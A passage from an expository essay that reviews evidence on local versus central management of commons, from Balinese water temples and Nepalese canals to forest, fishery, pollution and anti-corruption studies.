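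Lansing and Miller treat the episode as a natural experiment. But the government changed the seed, the number of crops and the system of coordination at the same time, and high-yielding varieties tend to be more vulnerable to pests, so the effect of coordination is hard to isolate. The timing of the recovery still suggests that coordination mattered a great deal. Neither article compares these terraces with similar ones that kept their old schedules, which would have been stronger evidence.

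### Two farmers on one stream

Hardin's argument implies that upstream farmers should take all the water they want. The anthropologist Lansing and the economist Miller built a two-player game to explain why Balinese farmers often share it. One player farms upstream and has first claim on the water, and the other farms downstream. Each chooses one of two planting dates, A or B, without knowing the other's choice. A full harvest is worth 1. If both plant on the same date, the downstream farmer runs short of water and loses a share δ (delta) of his crop. If they plant on different dates, pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share ρ (rho). The table gives the upstream farmer's harvest first.

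| | Downstream plants on A | Downstream plants on B |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream plants on A | 1, 1 − δ | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ |
| Upstream plants on B | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ | 1, 1 − δ |

The upstream farmer never runs short of water, so he always wants to plant on the same date as his neighbour. The downstream farmer wants this only if his crop loss from pests (ρ) would be at least as large as his loss from the water shortage (δ).

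Suppose pests are bad, with ρ at 0.5 and δ at 0.4. Planting together gives the upstream farmer 1 and the downstream farmer 0.6, for a total of 1.6. Planting apart gives each of them 0.5. If each chooses a date by tossing a coin, they plant together half the time, and the average total is 1.3. Both do better by planting together, but they still have to agree on a date, and dates A and B are equally good. A temple solves this by announcing a date. It needs no power to punish, because neither farmer gains by ignoring the date if he expects the other to keep to it.

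If pests are milder, with ρ at 0.3 and δ still at 0.4, planting together still yields a total of 1.6, and planting apart yields 1.4. But the downstream farmer gets 0.6 if they plant together and 0.7 if they plant apart, so he prefers a different date. The upstream farmer wants to plant on the same date, so the only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. The average total is then 1.5, with 0.85 for the upstream farmer and 0.65 for the downstream one.

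Both farmers can do better than by choosing at random if they share the water. If the upstream farmer lets enough through to take 0.12 of the loss himself, he harvests 0.88 and his neighbour 0.72, and the downstream farmer no longer gains by planting at a different time. Lansing and Miller show that some such bargain exists whenever ρ is between half of δ and δ. However, the upstream farmer could agree, wait until both have planted, and then take all the water. Announcing a planting date is therefore no longer enough, and the arrangement needs either punishment or the prospect of many more seasons together. This may be why subaks have fines. Lansing's fieldwork, which Brooks and colleagues quote, suggests that the temptation is real, since upstream farmers told him they often felt like taking slightly more than their share.

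Strangely, more dangerous pests can also raise the farmers' total in this game. If ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.45, the downstream farmer becomes willing to plant together without any water sharing, and the total can rise from 1.5 to 1.6. He is worse off, however, getting 0.6 instead of his earlier average of 0.65.

In 1998 researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were the worse problem. Six of the subaks formed three pairs in which one took most of its water from the other. Upstream farmers in these pairs worried more about pests and downstream farmers more about water, as the game predicts. Videotapes of subak heads' monthly meetings also fit the game, since the subaks synchronized more in years of heavy pest damage and less in years of light rain.

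### Copying the best neighbour

The thousands of farmers in a watershed can't all bargain face to face, as two farmers can. Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer had already built a computer model in 1993 of 172 subaks along two Balinese rivers, including rainfall, river flow, crop growth and the spread of pests. Each subak starts with a random planting schedule. At the end of each simulated year, it compares its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbours and copies the schedule of the most successful one if that neighbour did better.

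Within ten simulated years, the schedules settled into a pattern matching the one farmers followed under the temples. When Lansing and Miller reduced pest damage in the model, only small clusters of adjacent fields coordinated. At realistic levels, large blocks formed along the rivers. Harvests also evened out between subaks, at an average higher than any subak had reached before. This agrees with field evidence that 39 of 40 farmers thought their harvest was about the same as their neighbours'. Similar harvests give farmers less reason to resent the arrangement.

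The 2017 study asked whether individual farmers could produce the same result. Lansing and colleagues placed 10,000 farms on a square grid and gave each one of four schedules at random. A farm's harvest is

H = 5 − a / (0.1 + p) − b × w

where p is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule, w is the share of all farms on it, and a and b set the strength of pests and water shortage. In one of their runs, a is 0.5 and b is 9.6. At the random start, about a quarter of the nearby farms and a quarter of all farms share any given farm's schedule, and its harvest is about 1.2. If all the nearby farms adopt its schedule while the overall share stays at a quarter, its harvest rises to about 2.1. If all 10,000 farms followed one schedule, the water loss alone would be 9.6, almost twice a full harvest. The best arrangement therefore has blocks large enough to starve the pests, and several different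 schedules across the whole area.

Copying the best neighbour produced such blocks within about ten planting cycles. Copying what most neighbours did worked about as well, and copying a random neighbour worked worse. The block sizes followed the same statistical pattern as the patches of rice in satellite images of six regions of Bali. That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears only when b is about twenty times a, and Lansing and colleagues acknowledge that many other processes produce the same pattern.

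### Would a planner with this model have done as well?

Bali is evidence for nested governance rather than for a victory of villages over the state, because isolated villages could not have managed these rivers. The temples join subaks into groups that share a weir, join those groups along a stretch of river, and settle disputes between them. Lansing and Miller describe the temple system as "a centralized coordination device". Galesic puts the same idea in the title of a commentary on the 1993 model, *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up*.

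Some historians doubt that the system grew from the bottom up. They argue that kings and lords built dams, decided how to divide water and used the temples as political tools. Brooks and colleagues find the evidence for self-organization more compelling but think rulers may also have shaped the system. If the historians are even partly right, farmers may have inherited some of their coordination from rulers who could impose it.

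The simulation raises a more serious difficulty for opponents of planning. Its predictions of each subak's harvest had a correlation of about 0.90 with real yields over two harvests in 1989, so a computer could hold the knowledge that the government lacked in the 1970s. In the grid model, a planner could do very well immediately by dividing the map into four equal blocks, each with its own schedule. Nearly every farm would then share its schedule with all its neighbours, and no schedule would cover more than a quarter of the land.

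A real planner would have had a harder task than the researchers, who built their model after the disaster, drew on long fieldwork among the farmers, and tested it in a year when synchronized planting had returned. A model that is accurate for familiar schedules may not be accurate for schedules that nobody has tried. The planner would also have needed new reports on pests and rain every season and the farmers' willingness to let water pass at night when no official was watching, both of which the subaks' meetings supplied.

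The planners of the 1970s also had the wrong goal, which was to grow as many crops as possible. A better model of pests would have helped only if they had been willing to plant less often. A planner with the 1993 model and a sensible goal could probably have avoided the pest outbreaks and might have matched the subaks' yields. The subaks' firmer advantage was in containing errors. A subak that tried triple cropping alone would have had a bad harvest or two, and its neighbours would have had a reason not to copy it. The mandate spread the same mistake across most of southern Bali, and undoing it took about a decade.

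Bali's geography also makes local control easier than elsewhere. Farmers often take most or all of a river's flow, but groundwater refills it within a kilometre or two, so a group of subaks does little harm to people downstream. Lansing and colleagues contrast this with a desert river, where irrigation can affect people far downstream.

### Farmers' canals and state canals in Nepal

Nepal allows a larger comparison, because farmers run some of its canals and a government agency runs others. Elinor Ostrom first went there in the late 1980s to evaluate a decentralization programme, but it turned out to be among the most centralized she could find anywhere, and she studied canals instead. Her team coded 135 written case studies, then visited 80 systems to fill in missing facts and add new cases. The later dataset covered 231 systems, 183 managed by farmers and 48 by the agency.

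Ostrom reported in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* (2002) that the farmers' canals generally did better than the agency's on all the main measures. Their users kept them in better repair and grew more crops a year on the same land, and more of the water that entered at the top reached the bottom. Water is hardest to deliver at the tail end of a canal, because everyone upstream can take it first. Fifty-three percent of the farmers' systems delivered adequate and predictable water there, compared with 11 percent of the agency's. Yet most of the agency's canals had steel gates and concrete linings, while many of the farmers' dams were made of mud and wood.

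The poor dams may even have helped. Systems with permanent headworks, the structures that divert water from the river, performed worse than systems without them. Ostrom's explanation is that floods keep washing away a dam of stones and branches, and the farmers near the top of the canal need workers from the tail end to rebuild it. Those workers can demand water in return, so the need for cooperation restrains the farmers at the top. A concrete dam lasts for years without labour from the tail end, so the farmers at the top can ignore the people there. Lined canals did perform well, since they leaked less, and Ostrom thought permanent dams could also help if engineers first learned who had rights to the water and who owed labour.

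*Factors Affecting Collective Actions in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems of Nepal* (2018), a later analysis of 232 systems, partly supports this explanation. It found lower trust among farmers who had permanent headworks, but no clear link between headworks and maintenance. Lined canals were associated with both better maintenance and more trust. An earlier study of 48 systems in India had linked lining to worse maintenance, so the effect may depend on the place.

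The Chiregad project in western Nepal shows how new infrastructure can damage existing irrigation systems. Before it, farmers ran five canal systems that brought adequate water to five villages. With American aid, the government replaced them with one lined canal and a permanent dam, and appointed a new users' committee that included none of the five systems' water managers. Afterwards only three of the villages received water consistently. Regmi, who retells the case in *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, blames the neglect of the existing associations.

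The comparison may be unfair to the state, because nobody assigned Nepal's canals to farmers or officials at random. Agency canals are usually larger, and large canals are harder to run. A Ford Foundation officer raised this objection early, and the team added larger farmers' systems and smaller agency ones to the comparison. The gap remained, even after they also allowed for slope and other physical features.

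Other differences are harder to rule out. Farmers may have built canals where digging was easy and neighbours already trusted one another, and left the difficult sites to the government. Associations that collapsed long ago may be missing from the case studies. Regmi's research in the Chitwan district shows how much the river matters. Canals on its gently sloping east-west rivers had water for more of the year and supported more crops than canals on its steep, seasonal north-south rivers. Yet farmers on the north-south rivers followed their rules more strictly. Judging the rules by harvests alone would therefore have favoured the group that followed them less strictly.

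Site differences probably do not explain the whole gap between 53 percent and 11 percent. But we cannot tell from these figures what would happen if the government gave an average state canal to its users. Regmi warns that farmers who receive a canal this way often do not put time into it, and that officials have little interest in building up an association.

Self-management also left many people short of water. Nearly half of the farmers' systems failed the tail-end test, and Ostrom noted that some had collapsed completely. Pariyar (2010), in *Property Rights or Property Wrong*, compared households on three canals, one run by farmers, one by the agency and one jointly. Dalits (the lowest group in the caste order), tail-end farmers, smallholders and households headed by women generally had weaker access to water. These groups fared significantly better on the farmers' canal, but the study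 covered only one canal of each type, so the difference may have had other causes.

### Eight principles and two reviews

Ostrom had meanwhile been looking for what long-lived commons share. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) examined Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese village forests, and irrigation communities in Spain and the Philippines, some of them centuries old. The specific rules varied too much from place to place to explain why these commons had lasted, so she proposed eight broader "design principles".

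Twenty years later, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) gathered 91 studies relevant to the principles and coded 77 cases involving irrigation, forests, fisheries and other resources. It split three of the principles in two. For each condition, the table shows how many cases succeeded among those that met it and among those that did not. The totals differ because many case studies lacked information on some conditions.

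| Principle | Successes where users met it | Successes where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear rules say who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. The resource itself has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Limits on use suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Users who benefit more contribute more | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
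| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government accepts users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Larger resources have several nested layers of governance | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

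Every condition was associated with success, most strongly the presence of monitors who answer to the users. Studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them about as well as studies designed to test them, which is evidence that the pattern doesn't merely reflect bias among researchers who admire her. Cause and effect are harder to separate. Users who already get on well may find it easier to hold meetings and share costs, and one study of Indian forests suggested that villagers hired guards because their forest was already in poor condition.

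Critics also say that the principles can exist on paper while powerful people make the decisions, and that firm boundaries do not suit herders who negotiate access to pasture as the seasons change. The nine mainly theoretical studies in the review were much less favourable to the principles than those with field evidence.

Baggio and colleagues recoded 69 of the cases using a stricter definition of success, which required neither ecological decline nor serious conflict and mistrust among users. Successful cases met an average of 8.7 of the eleven conditions, and failures met 4.3. Among irrigation systems, 86 percent of those that met more than nine succeeded, compared with 30 percent of those that met fewer than six. Baggio and colleagues argue that combinations of principles matter and that the presence of any single one reveals very little. Rules that suit local conditions and a fair match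 between contributions and benefits were important for all three types of resource studied. However, only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, and the coding sometimes disagreed with Cox and colleagues' coding of the same case.

The two conditions that matter most for polycentric power, official acceptance of users' rules and nested layers, had the weakest links with success in the 2010 review. For nested layers, a gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. The link may be weak because the test pooled villages that share a river and need a higher council with villages that have their own small spring and little need of one.

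## 1998 to 2026: larger studies of local control over pasture, forests and fish

The commons from which Ostrom derived her design principles were not a random sample, because researchers write about villages they have heard of and rarely visit one whose forest disappeared long ago. From the late 1990s, satellite images let researchers measure grass and tree cover across whole regions, including places where no one had done a case study.

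In *State Policy and Pasture Degradation in Inner Asia* (1998), the anthropologist David Sneath asked why the steppe was in such different condition in Mongolia, northern China and southern Siberia. Mongolian herders still shared pastures in groups and moved their animals between them with the seasons. Russia and China had settled their herders in state collectives, and China had since divided much of its pasture among households. By his figures, about a tenth of the Mongolian pasture was degraded, more than a third of the Chinese and about three quarters of the Russian.

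Those gaps are some evidence against both of Hardin's remedies, state control and private ownership. But the comparison covers only three countries, and they differed in much besides their grazing rules. Mongolia also had collectives under communism, but they kept the herds moving, so mobility may matter more than who was in charge. Specialists also disagree about how to measure degradation, and some think reports of it in Inner Mongolia, on the Chinese side, are exaggerated. It is clearer that private allotments did not restrain the herders there. The number of grazing animals grew about fivefold in sixty years and was still rising after household rights had been the norm for two decades.

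### Which land the villages got

Comparisons of forests under different managers can suffer from selection bias, which arises when whatever decided who controls a piece of land also affects its condition. If a government keeps the thick forest for its timber and leaves the scrub to the villages, a later satellite image will show thick state forest and thin village forest even if both managers did equally well. The bias can also favour the villages, because those that ask for control may be the ones whose residents already cooperate.

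Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta (2005; final version 2009) dealt with this problem in *Does Decentralization Work?*, a study of the Himalayas of northern India. They studied whether village councils kept forests in as good condition as the state did, and at what cost. Between 1890 and 1920, the colonial government had taken over large areas of forest that villagers regarded as their own. After protests, it lifted its restrictions on most of the oak forests. People from many villages could then use these forests, which quickly deteriorated. From 1930, the government let villages elect councils to manage forests of their own. Village land outside the council forests stayed reserved for residents, but nobody managed it.

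The study measured crown cover, the share of ground under treetops, from satellite images taken in 1998 and 2000. These are the unadjusted averages.

| | State forests | Council forests | Unmanaged village forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown cover, broadleaved (%) | 75.9 | 64.9 | 49.8 |
| Crown cover, pine (%) | 33.9 | 42.2 | 37.9 |
| People within reach, per hectare | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1.57 |
| Round trip to nearest road (hours) | 2.13 | 1.55 | 1.45 |

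In broadleaved forest, which made up about three quarters of the total, crown cover was 11 percentage points higher on state land than on council land. But the state's forests were farther from roads and had half as many people nearby to cut them. For a fairer comparison, Somanathan and colleagues marked out some 270 pairs of strips on opposite sides of boundaries between state and council land. Each strip was 50 metres wide and lay 75 metres back from the boundary. Between these strips, the difference in broadleaved crown cover was 5.4 percentage points.

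Most of the remaining 5.4-point difference came from the direction the slopes faced. North-facing slopes in these mountains get less sun and hold more moisture, so trees grow more densely on them, and colonial officials had tended to put those slopes on the state's side of the line. On a scale from 0 for south to 1 for north, the state's strips scored 0.15 higher. Going from 0 to 1 went with about 30.5 points more crown cover, so slope direction accounts for 0.15 × 30.5, or about 4.6 points. The final difference was 0.7 of a point in the state's favour, which is indistinguishable from chance. But the margin of error is about five points either way, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for either side.

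Forest officials suspected that villagers were sparing their own trees by cutting the state's, and the comparison of strips could not rule this out. If that were happening, council forests should be thicker where plenty of state forest is nearby, and state forests should be thinner near council land. The data showed neither pattern.

Somanathan and colleagues also used matching across the whole area. They used population, slope and similar features to estimate how likely each plot was to have become state forest, then compared state and council plots with similar odds. Broadleaved forests were again nearly equal. Council pine forests had 9 to 15 points more crown cover, but when one large valley was left out, the advantage fell to about 4 points and could have been due to chance. Matching can only correct for measured features, and soil quality was not measured. If officials took the best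 soil as well as the best slopes, the councils did better than these results suggest.

The difference in cost was much larger. In 2002–03 the state spent 862 rupees per hectare on its forests, while the councils and the officials who supervised them spent 65. The ratio was closer to six to one in the mid-1990s, before the state's spending rose, and these figures exclude the time council members volunteered. Still, the villages kept their forests in about the same condition as the state's for a small fraction of the money, which is good evidence that local control performs well on average.

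### Eighteen thousand community forests in Nepal

*Reductions in deforestation and poverty from decentralized forest management in Nepal* (Oldekop, Sims and colleagues, 2019) tracked forests and poverty across the country from 2000 to 2012, using census data and records of more than 18,000 community forests. It compared subdistricts that had community forests with subdistricts that had none but started out similar in wealth, terrain and other respects. The study measured whether forests were recovering or declining, which a single set of images cannot show, so an area did not look more successful just because it started with more forest.

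The University of Manchester's brief *Community forest management simultaneously reduces poverty and deforestation in Nepal* reports 37 percent less deforestation and 4.3 percent less poverty. Per subdistrict, this amounts to 14 fewer households in poverty and only 1.7 hectares of forest saved over the period, which implies that only about 4.6 hectares would otherwise have been lost. Larger and older community forests prevented more deforestation than others, while those in poorer areas prevented less.

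The main weakness is again that the matching leaves out some differences between villages. A village with a respected headman might both register its forest early and look after it well, but census data don't show whether a headman is respected. The choice of outcome also matters. *The effects of the Nepal community forestry program on biodiversity conservation*, another national study that used matching, found more biodiversity in community forests but perhaps less stored carbon. Villagers who cut firewood and timber without clearing the land could produce that result, and satellite data that record only lost tree cover would not show it.

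The results also depend on what community forests are compared with. *Community Forestry Management* (Economic Development & Institutions, 2021) reports a 2018 finding by Bluffstone and colleagues that forests under formal user groups stored no more carbon than forests that communities managed informally. This does not contradict Oldekop and colleagues, because a certificate may make a large difference only to villages that do not already control their forests in practice.

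### Legal title and outsiders

The people who clear forest in the Brazilian Amazon often come from elsewhere. Some log or mine land illegally to show "productive use" and so gain title to it, according to UC San Diego's *Indigenous property rights protect the Amazon rainforest*. An Indigenous territory passes through several official stages, ending with homologation, a presidential decree. The land remains federal property, but the decree gives the people who live there permanent possession and exclusive use.

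Baragwanath and Bayi (2020), in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, tested whether that last step protects the forest. They used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 and regression discontinuity, comparing forest just inside a territory's border with forest just outside it. Land on either side usually has similar soil, rainfall and distance from a road, so an abrupt change in clearing at the border is probably related to the border. They also used the date of the decree to compare territories that had full rights at a given time with those still waiting for them.

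Clearing fell by an average of 66 percent inside territories with full rights, according to ENN's *Indigenous property rights protect the Amazon rainforest*, and there was no such effect in territories without them. The design deals well with selection bias, because remoteness or poor soil would protect a territory as much before the presidential decree as after it. It assumes that presidents did not time their decrees to local deforestation trends. If loggers who lose access to a territory move across the border, the gap between clearing inside and outside overstates the amount of forest saved.

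Two later studies had similar results. *Formalizing tenure of Indigenous lands improved forest outcomes in the Atlantic Forest* (Benzeev, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found benefits in a different and more heavily settled part of Brazil. A 2023 follow-up by Baragwanath, Bayi and Nilesh Shinde, summarized by the Hoover Institution, found that full title also helped forest grow back on cleared land.

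But these results do not show that communal ownership is better than other kinds. *Land tenure drives Brazil's deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts* (Pacheco and Meyer, 2022) compared six kinds of tenure, including private land, parks and Indigenous territories, across many regions and periods. In most settings, public land with no clear holder lost more forest than any of the alternatives, and transferring it to private owners often reduced the losses. Much of the benefit in Brazil may therefore come from settling who holds the land, so that people can no longer gain it by clearing it.

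Fishers have a harder time keeping outsiders away because boats can come from anywhere. In 2011, Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo published the largest study of shared control over fisheries. They scored 130 fisheries that fishers and governments managed together on eight outcomes, covering both fish stocks and fishers' livelihoods. According to the University of Washington, 40 percent did well on at least six outcomes and another 25 percent on four or five. Successful fisheries tended to have respected local leaders, strong social ties, catch quotas and protected areas run by the community.

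This study is weaker evidence than the forest studies. All 130 fisheries had joint management, so it has no comparison group under purely central or purely local control. Fisheries that scientists have written about are also more likely to be orderly, and success may make it easier for a fishery to keep its leaders. Cinner and colleagues (2012) warn that joint management can also create new incentives to overfish and worsen existing inequalities.

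A smaller study shows how local management can fail without support from higher authorities. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, followed fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California who set up their own marine reserves in 2002. Shellfish recovered quickly, but news of the recovery spread along the coast and drew poachers from other towns. The local fishers had no official backing to turn them away and soon began to break their own rules. This is only one case, but the researchers were present before, during and after the reserves' success, so they could observe the order of events.

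### Monitors assigned by lot

A randomized trial avoids selection bias more directly. If a lottery decides which villages get a programme, the villages that miss out should resemble the others, even in traits nobody measured. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) pools six coordinated randomized trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Researchers assigned monitoring to 400 communities and compared them with 347 that did not receive it.

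Among Ostrom's principles, having monitors who answer to the users had the strongest link with success. Slough and colleagues wanted to know whether an outside organization could introduce such monitors and whether they would make a difference, a narrower question than whether communities manage resources better than governments do. Most of the programmes trained a few residents and paid them for about a year to check a forest or water supply and report to their neighbours. In five of the countries, at least 80 percent of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter, according to Purohit's brief of the same title. Far fewer did in Brazil, partly because the water sensors could not be used everywhere and the organizers had a weaker local presence.

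In the pooled results from the six countries, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and made people somewhat better informed and more satisfied. The reductions were largest where overuse had been worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's willingness to protect the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. A year is a short time to measure effects on a forest, and nobody knows how many monitors would continue without pay.

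*Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) reports a trial in 110 Ugandan villages with legal rights to manage a shared forest. The villages already met most of Ostrom's conditions at least partly, with clear boundaries, penalties that grew with the offence and ways to settle disputes. They lacked another of her conditions, monitoring by residents, because outsiders did most of the patrolling. For the trial, six people in each of 60 villages walked set paths into the forest every month, counted cut trees and other signs of use, and presented the results at a village meeting.

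Overall forest use did not fall. Satellite images suggested that the area around the monitored paths lost less forest, but the estimated reduction was fragile and only about 450 square metres per village. Losses rose by about 12,600 square metres per village, 28 times as much, in less closely watched forest nearby and in forest next to neighbouring villages. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that fear of punishment pushed at least part of the cutting to places without monitors.

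Displacement of this kind, which the American police surveys could not detect, casts some doubt on studies that look only at the managed forest. If success is measured only within a village's boundary, a village can score better by moving its damage elsewhere. In principle, a body that covers the whole forest would remedy this. *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management* offers some support for higher-level supervision. In Ethiopia, Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues added monitoring from above to some community forests and from below to others, and they interpret their results as evidence in favour of government oversight.

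### Which parts of local control matter

The most recent review, the Green Climate Fund's *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (2025), covers 45 impact evaluations from developing countries. On average, land tenure reforms had no statistically significant effect on deforestation, livelihoods or stored carbon. Schemes that involved residents in managing the forest, and reforms that clarified communal or Indigenous rights, appeared to do better.

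An average over such different reforms is hard to interpret, since a title for a single farmer and a title for an Indigenous nation may have little in common. The evidence is also thin relative to the number of programmes worldwide. 3ie (2025), an organization that reviews development research, searched for rigorous evaluations, published between 2000 and 2023, that measured how three kinds of land programme affected both nature and people. It found evaluations covering 60 programmes. *Land use change and forestry update 2024* (3ie, 2024) notes that most research on land use still relies on matching and similar methods. Unmeasured differences between villages could therefore explain many of the results.

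*A global analysis of the social and environmental outcomes of community forests* (Hajjar, Oldekop and colleagues, 2020) covers a broader set of 643 cases from 51 countries. Most reported gains for the environment and for incomes. But official programmes often reduced people's access to the forest and their rights over it, even though securing those rights was one of the main aims of community forests. Many of the cases lack a proper comparison group, so they are better evidence that this harm occurs than of how much good the programmes did.

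A government that hands its forests over to villages can therefore reasonably hope for forests in about the same condition at lower cost, provided the villages get real control, but it can't count on saving trees. None of these studies tests the other claim for polycentric power, that it protects people from ruin, because they measure the average condition of forests and not how many fail together.

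Legal title seems to matter most where outsiders are the threat and clearing land is a way to claim it, as in the Amazon. Formal recognition adds less in a Nepalese village that already runs its own forest. The right to exclude outsiders does not by itself stop residents from overusing what they have. In the Himalayas, council forests and unmanaged village forests were both for residents only, but within the same village the council's broadleaved forest had about 12 percentage points more crown cover. Somanathan and colleagues found no sign that councils had picked the better slopes.

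Councils made rules and 70 percent of them hired watchmen, but this does not fully explain their results, because councils made no clear difference in pine forest. Villagers could not sell timber and needed permission even to fell a tree for their own use, so they had less reason to protect pines than oaks, which gave them fodder and manure. Rules and watchmen do little good unless people benefit from the forest. This may also be why monitoring alone achieved so little in Uganda, where it raised the chance of getting caught but added no reward for leaving trees standing.

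The experiments cover only some forms of support from higher authorities. Kahsay and colleagues tested monitoring from above, but no study here randomly assigned legal backing against outsiders or official help in collecting fines. Yet most of the successes relied on the state's legal authority. A Brazilian president had to sign the decree that kept loggers out. Himalayan councils could take unpaid fines only to the government or the courts, which was so expensive that they usually relied on social pressure instead.

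The same government could also take away the councils' independence. An official already controlled their bank accounts. In the late 1990s the state created many new councils on paper without the villagers' informed consent, and in 2001 it gave forest officials powers over all of them. The councils whose forests matched the state's in 1998 had more freedom than later councils did.

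## 2007 to 2026: cases where dividing authority did harm or central control did better

Himalayan villages kept their forests in about the same condition as the state did, but Indonesia's move to local control went much worse. President Suharto fell in 1998, and from 2001 new laws gave wide powers to some 300 district governments. The district forest offices had been branches of the national ministry, but now they answered to the head of the district. Their staff checked logs at sawmills and concession gates, and issued the transport permits that every legal log needed. Large-scale illegal logging, which by one estimate made up 60 to 80 percent of all logging, therefore required their help.

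Districts soon began to split, partly because each one received a fixed grant. On the main forest islands, their number rose from 189 in 2000 to 312 in 2008. Burgess, Hansen and colleagues (2012) used these splits in *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics* to test whether having more local authorities led to more logging.

### Districts that sell the same timber

The model treats each district head as a seller of logging permits, some legal and some issued in return for bribes. Companies can log in any district and will pay up to the difference between the price of a log and the cost of cutting it. All the districts in a province supply one timber market, because Indonesia bans the export of raw logs and mountains make it hard to move them to the next province. Each head decides how many permits to sell, taking the other districts' numbers as given, which economists call Cournot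 competition.

Suppose that cutting a log costs 10 and that logs sell for 100 minus the number cut in the province. A single district would earn the most by selling 45 permits at a bribe of 45 each. If the province is split into two districts selling 22.5 permits each, and one of them sells one more, the price of logs falls by 1. That district gains 21.5 in bribes, while its neighbour loses 22.5. Like Hardin's herder, each district bears only part of the loss from taking more, so both keep selling until each has sold 30.

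| Districts | Permits sold by each | Total logs cut | Price of a log | Bribe per log | Total bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 25 | 15 | 1,125 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 800 |

In this example, one corrupt official protects the forest better than eight do, because he keeps permits scarce in order to keep bribes high.

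Official statistics miss most illegal logging, so Burgess and colleagues measured clearing from satellite images at a resolution of 250 metres. Each additional district raised the rate of clearing in its province by about 3.9 percent immediately and 8.2 percent after three years. Log prices fell by 3.4 percent over the three years, as the model predicts. Clearing rose by about 15 percent after three years even in conservation forest, much of it national parks, where all logging was illegal.

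Other explanations fit less well. If new forest offices were too disorganized to enforce the law, clearing should have jumped and then fallen back, and it should have been worst in the newly separated part of the district, but neither happened. More districts might have won a province a larger legal quota, but that cannot explain extra clearing where the quota was zero. Clearing also showed no unusual trend before the splits. When Burgess and colleagues allowed each province its own trend, the immediate effect became too uncertain to distinguish from chance, but the three-year effect could still be distinguished.

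The study compares provinces that have more districts with provinces that have fewer. It does not compare district control with central control. Suharto's ministry had given most logging concessions to a few conglomerates close to the regime. The satellite data begin only in 2001, so they cannot show whether the forests did better under him.

The model also assumes that a company needs permission from only one district. If the company had to truck its logs through five districts and pay a bribe in each, adding districts could raise its costs and reduce logging. Supporters of polycentric power value scattered veto points that work this way, with any one authority able to stop a harmful act, but in Indonesia any one authority could allow it.

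### Sewage near county borders

Rivers can carry one government's pollution into another's territory. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, studied pollution in Brazilian rivers as the number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. Counties control zoning, can fine polluters, and decide whether to tolerate riverside settlements without sewers. A mayor who cares only about local voters will be least strict just upstream of where the river leaves the county, and that point moves when a county splits.

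The study compared 5,989 quarterly readings of biochemical oxygen demand, which rises with the amount of organic waste in the water, at the same places before and after borders moved. Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 percent with each kilometre closer to the border where the river left the county, and it rose fastest near the border. Each extra border between two monitoring stations added about 3 percent. For a typical station, one new border nearby meant about 9 percent more pollution, which brought the average reading close to the acceptable limit for recreation.

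The counties that split were more developed than others, which could have affected their rivers in other ways. But general development would not explain why pollution rose just upstream of the new borders. Pollution from soil erosion, which mayors can hardly control, showed no such pattern. Satellite images of night lights did show extra growth along downstream stretches of rivers, though the effect was very small.

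Hilary Sigman found a similar problem in the United States, where states can take over enforcement of the federal Clean Water Act. In *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, she estimates that states with this power let their neighbours bear some of the costs, and that water quality is 4 percent worse as a result.

### Auditors and village meetings in Java

Villagers have a reason to watch the officials running a local road project, because theft leaves them with a worse road. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether such local monitoring works as well as central inspection. The trial covered 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Villages chosen by lottery learned before work began that the central audit agency was certain to inspect their project, compared with the usual chance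 of about 4 percent.

A separate lottery decided which villages got help monitoring the project themselves. Some received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where project leaders had to account for their spending. Others received the invitations and anonymous comment forms, and an enumerator read out a summary of the comments at each meeting.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the roads contained. Interviewers asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The missing money was the difference between the cost estimated from this information and the cost in the village's accounts. It averaged 27.7 percent in villages without a guaranteed audit, and a guaranteed audit cut it by about 8 percentage points. Invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but neither invitations nor comment forms reduced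 missing money by more than about 3 percentage points on average, which could have been due to chance.

Invitations helped villagers protect their own wages, cutting missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but did not reduce missing materials, which cost far more. A worker keeps any stolen wages he recovers, but if he exposes missing gravel, he shares the better road with about 2,500 other adults.

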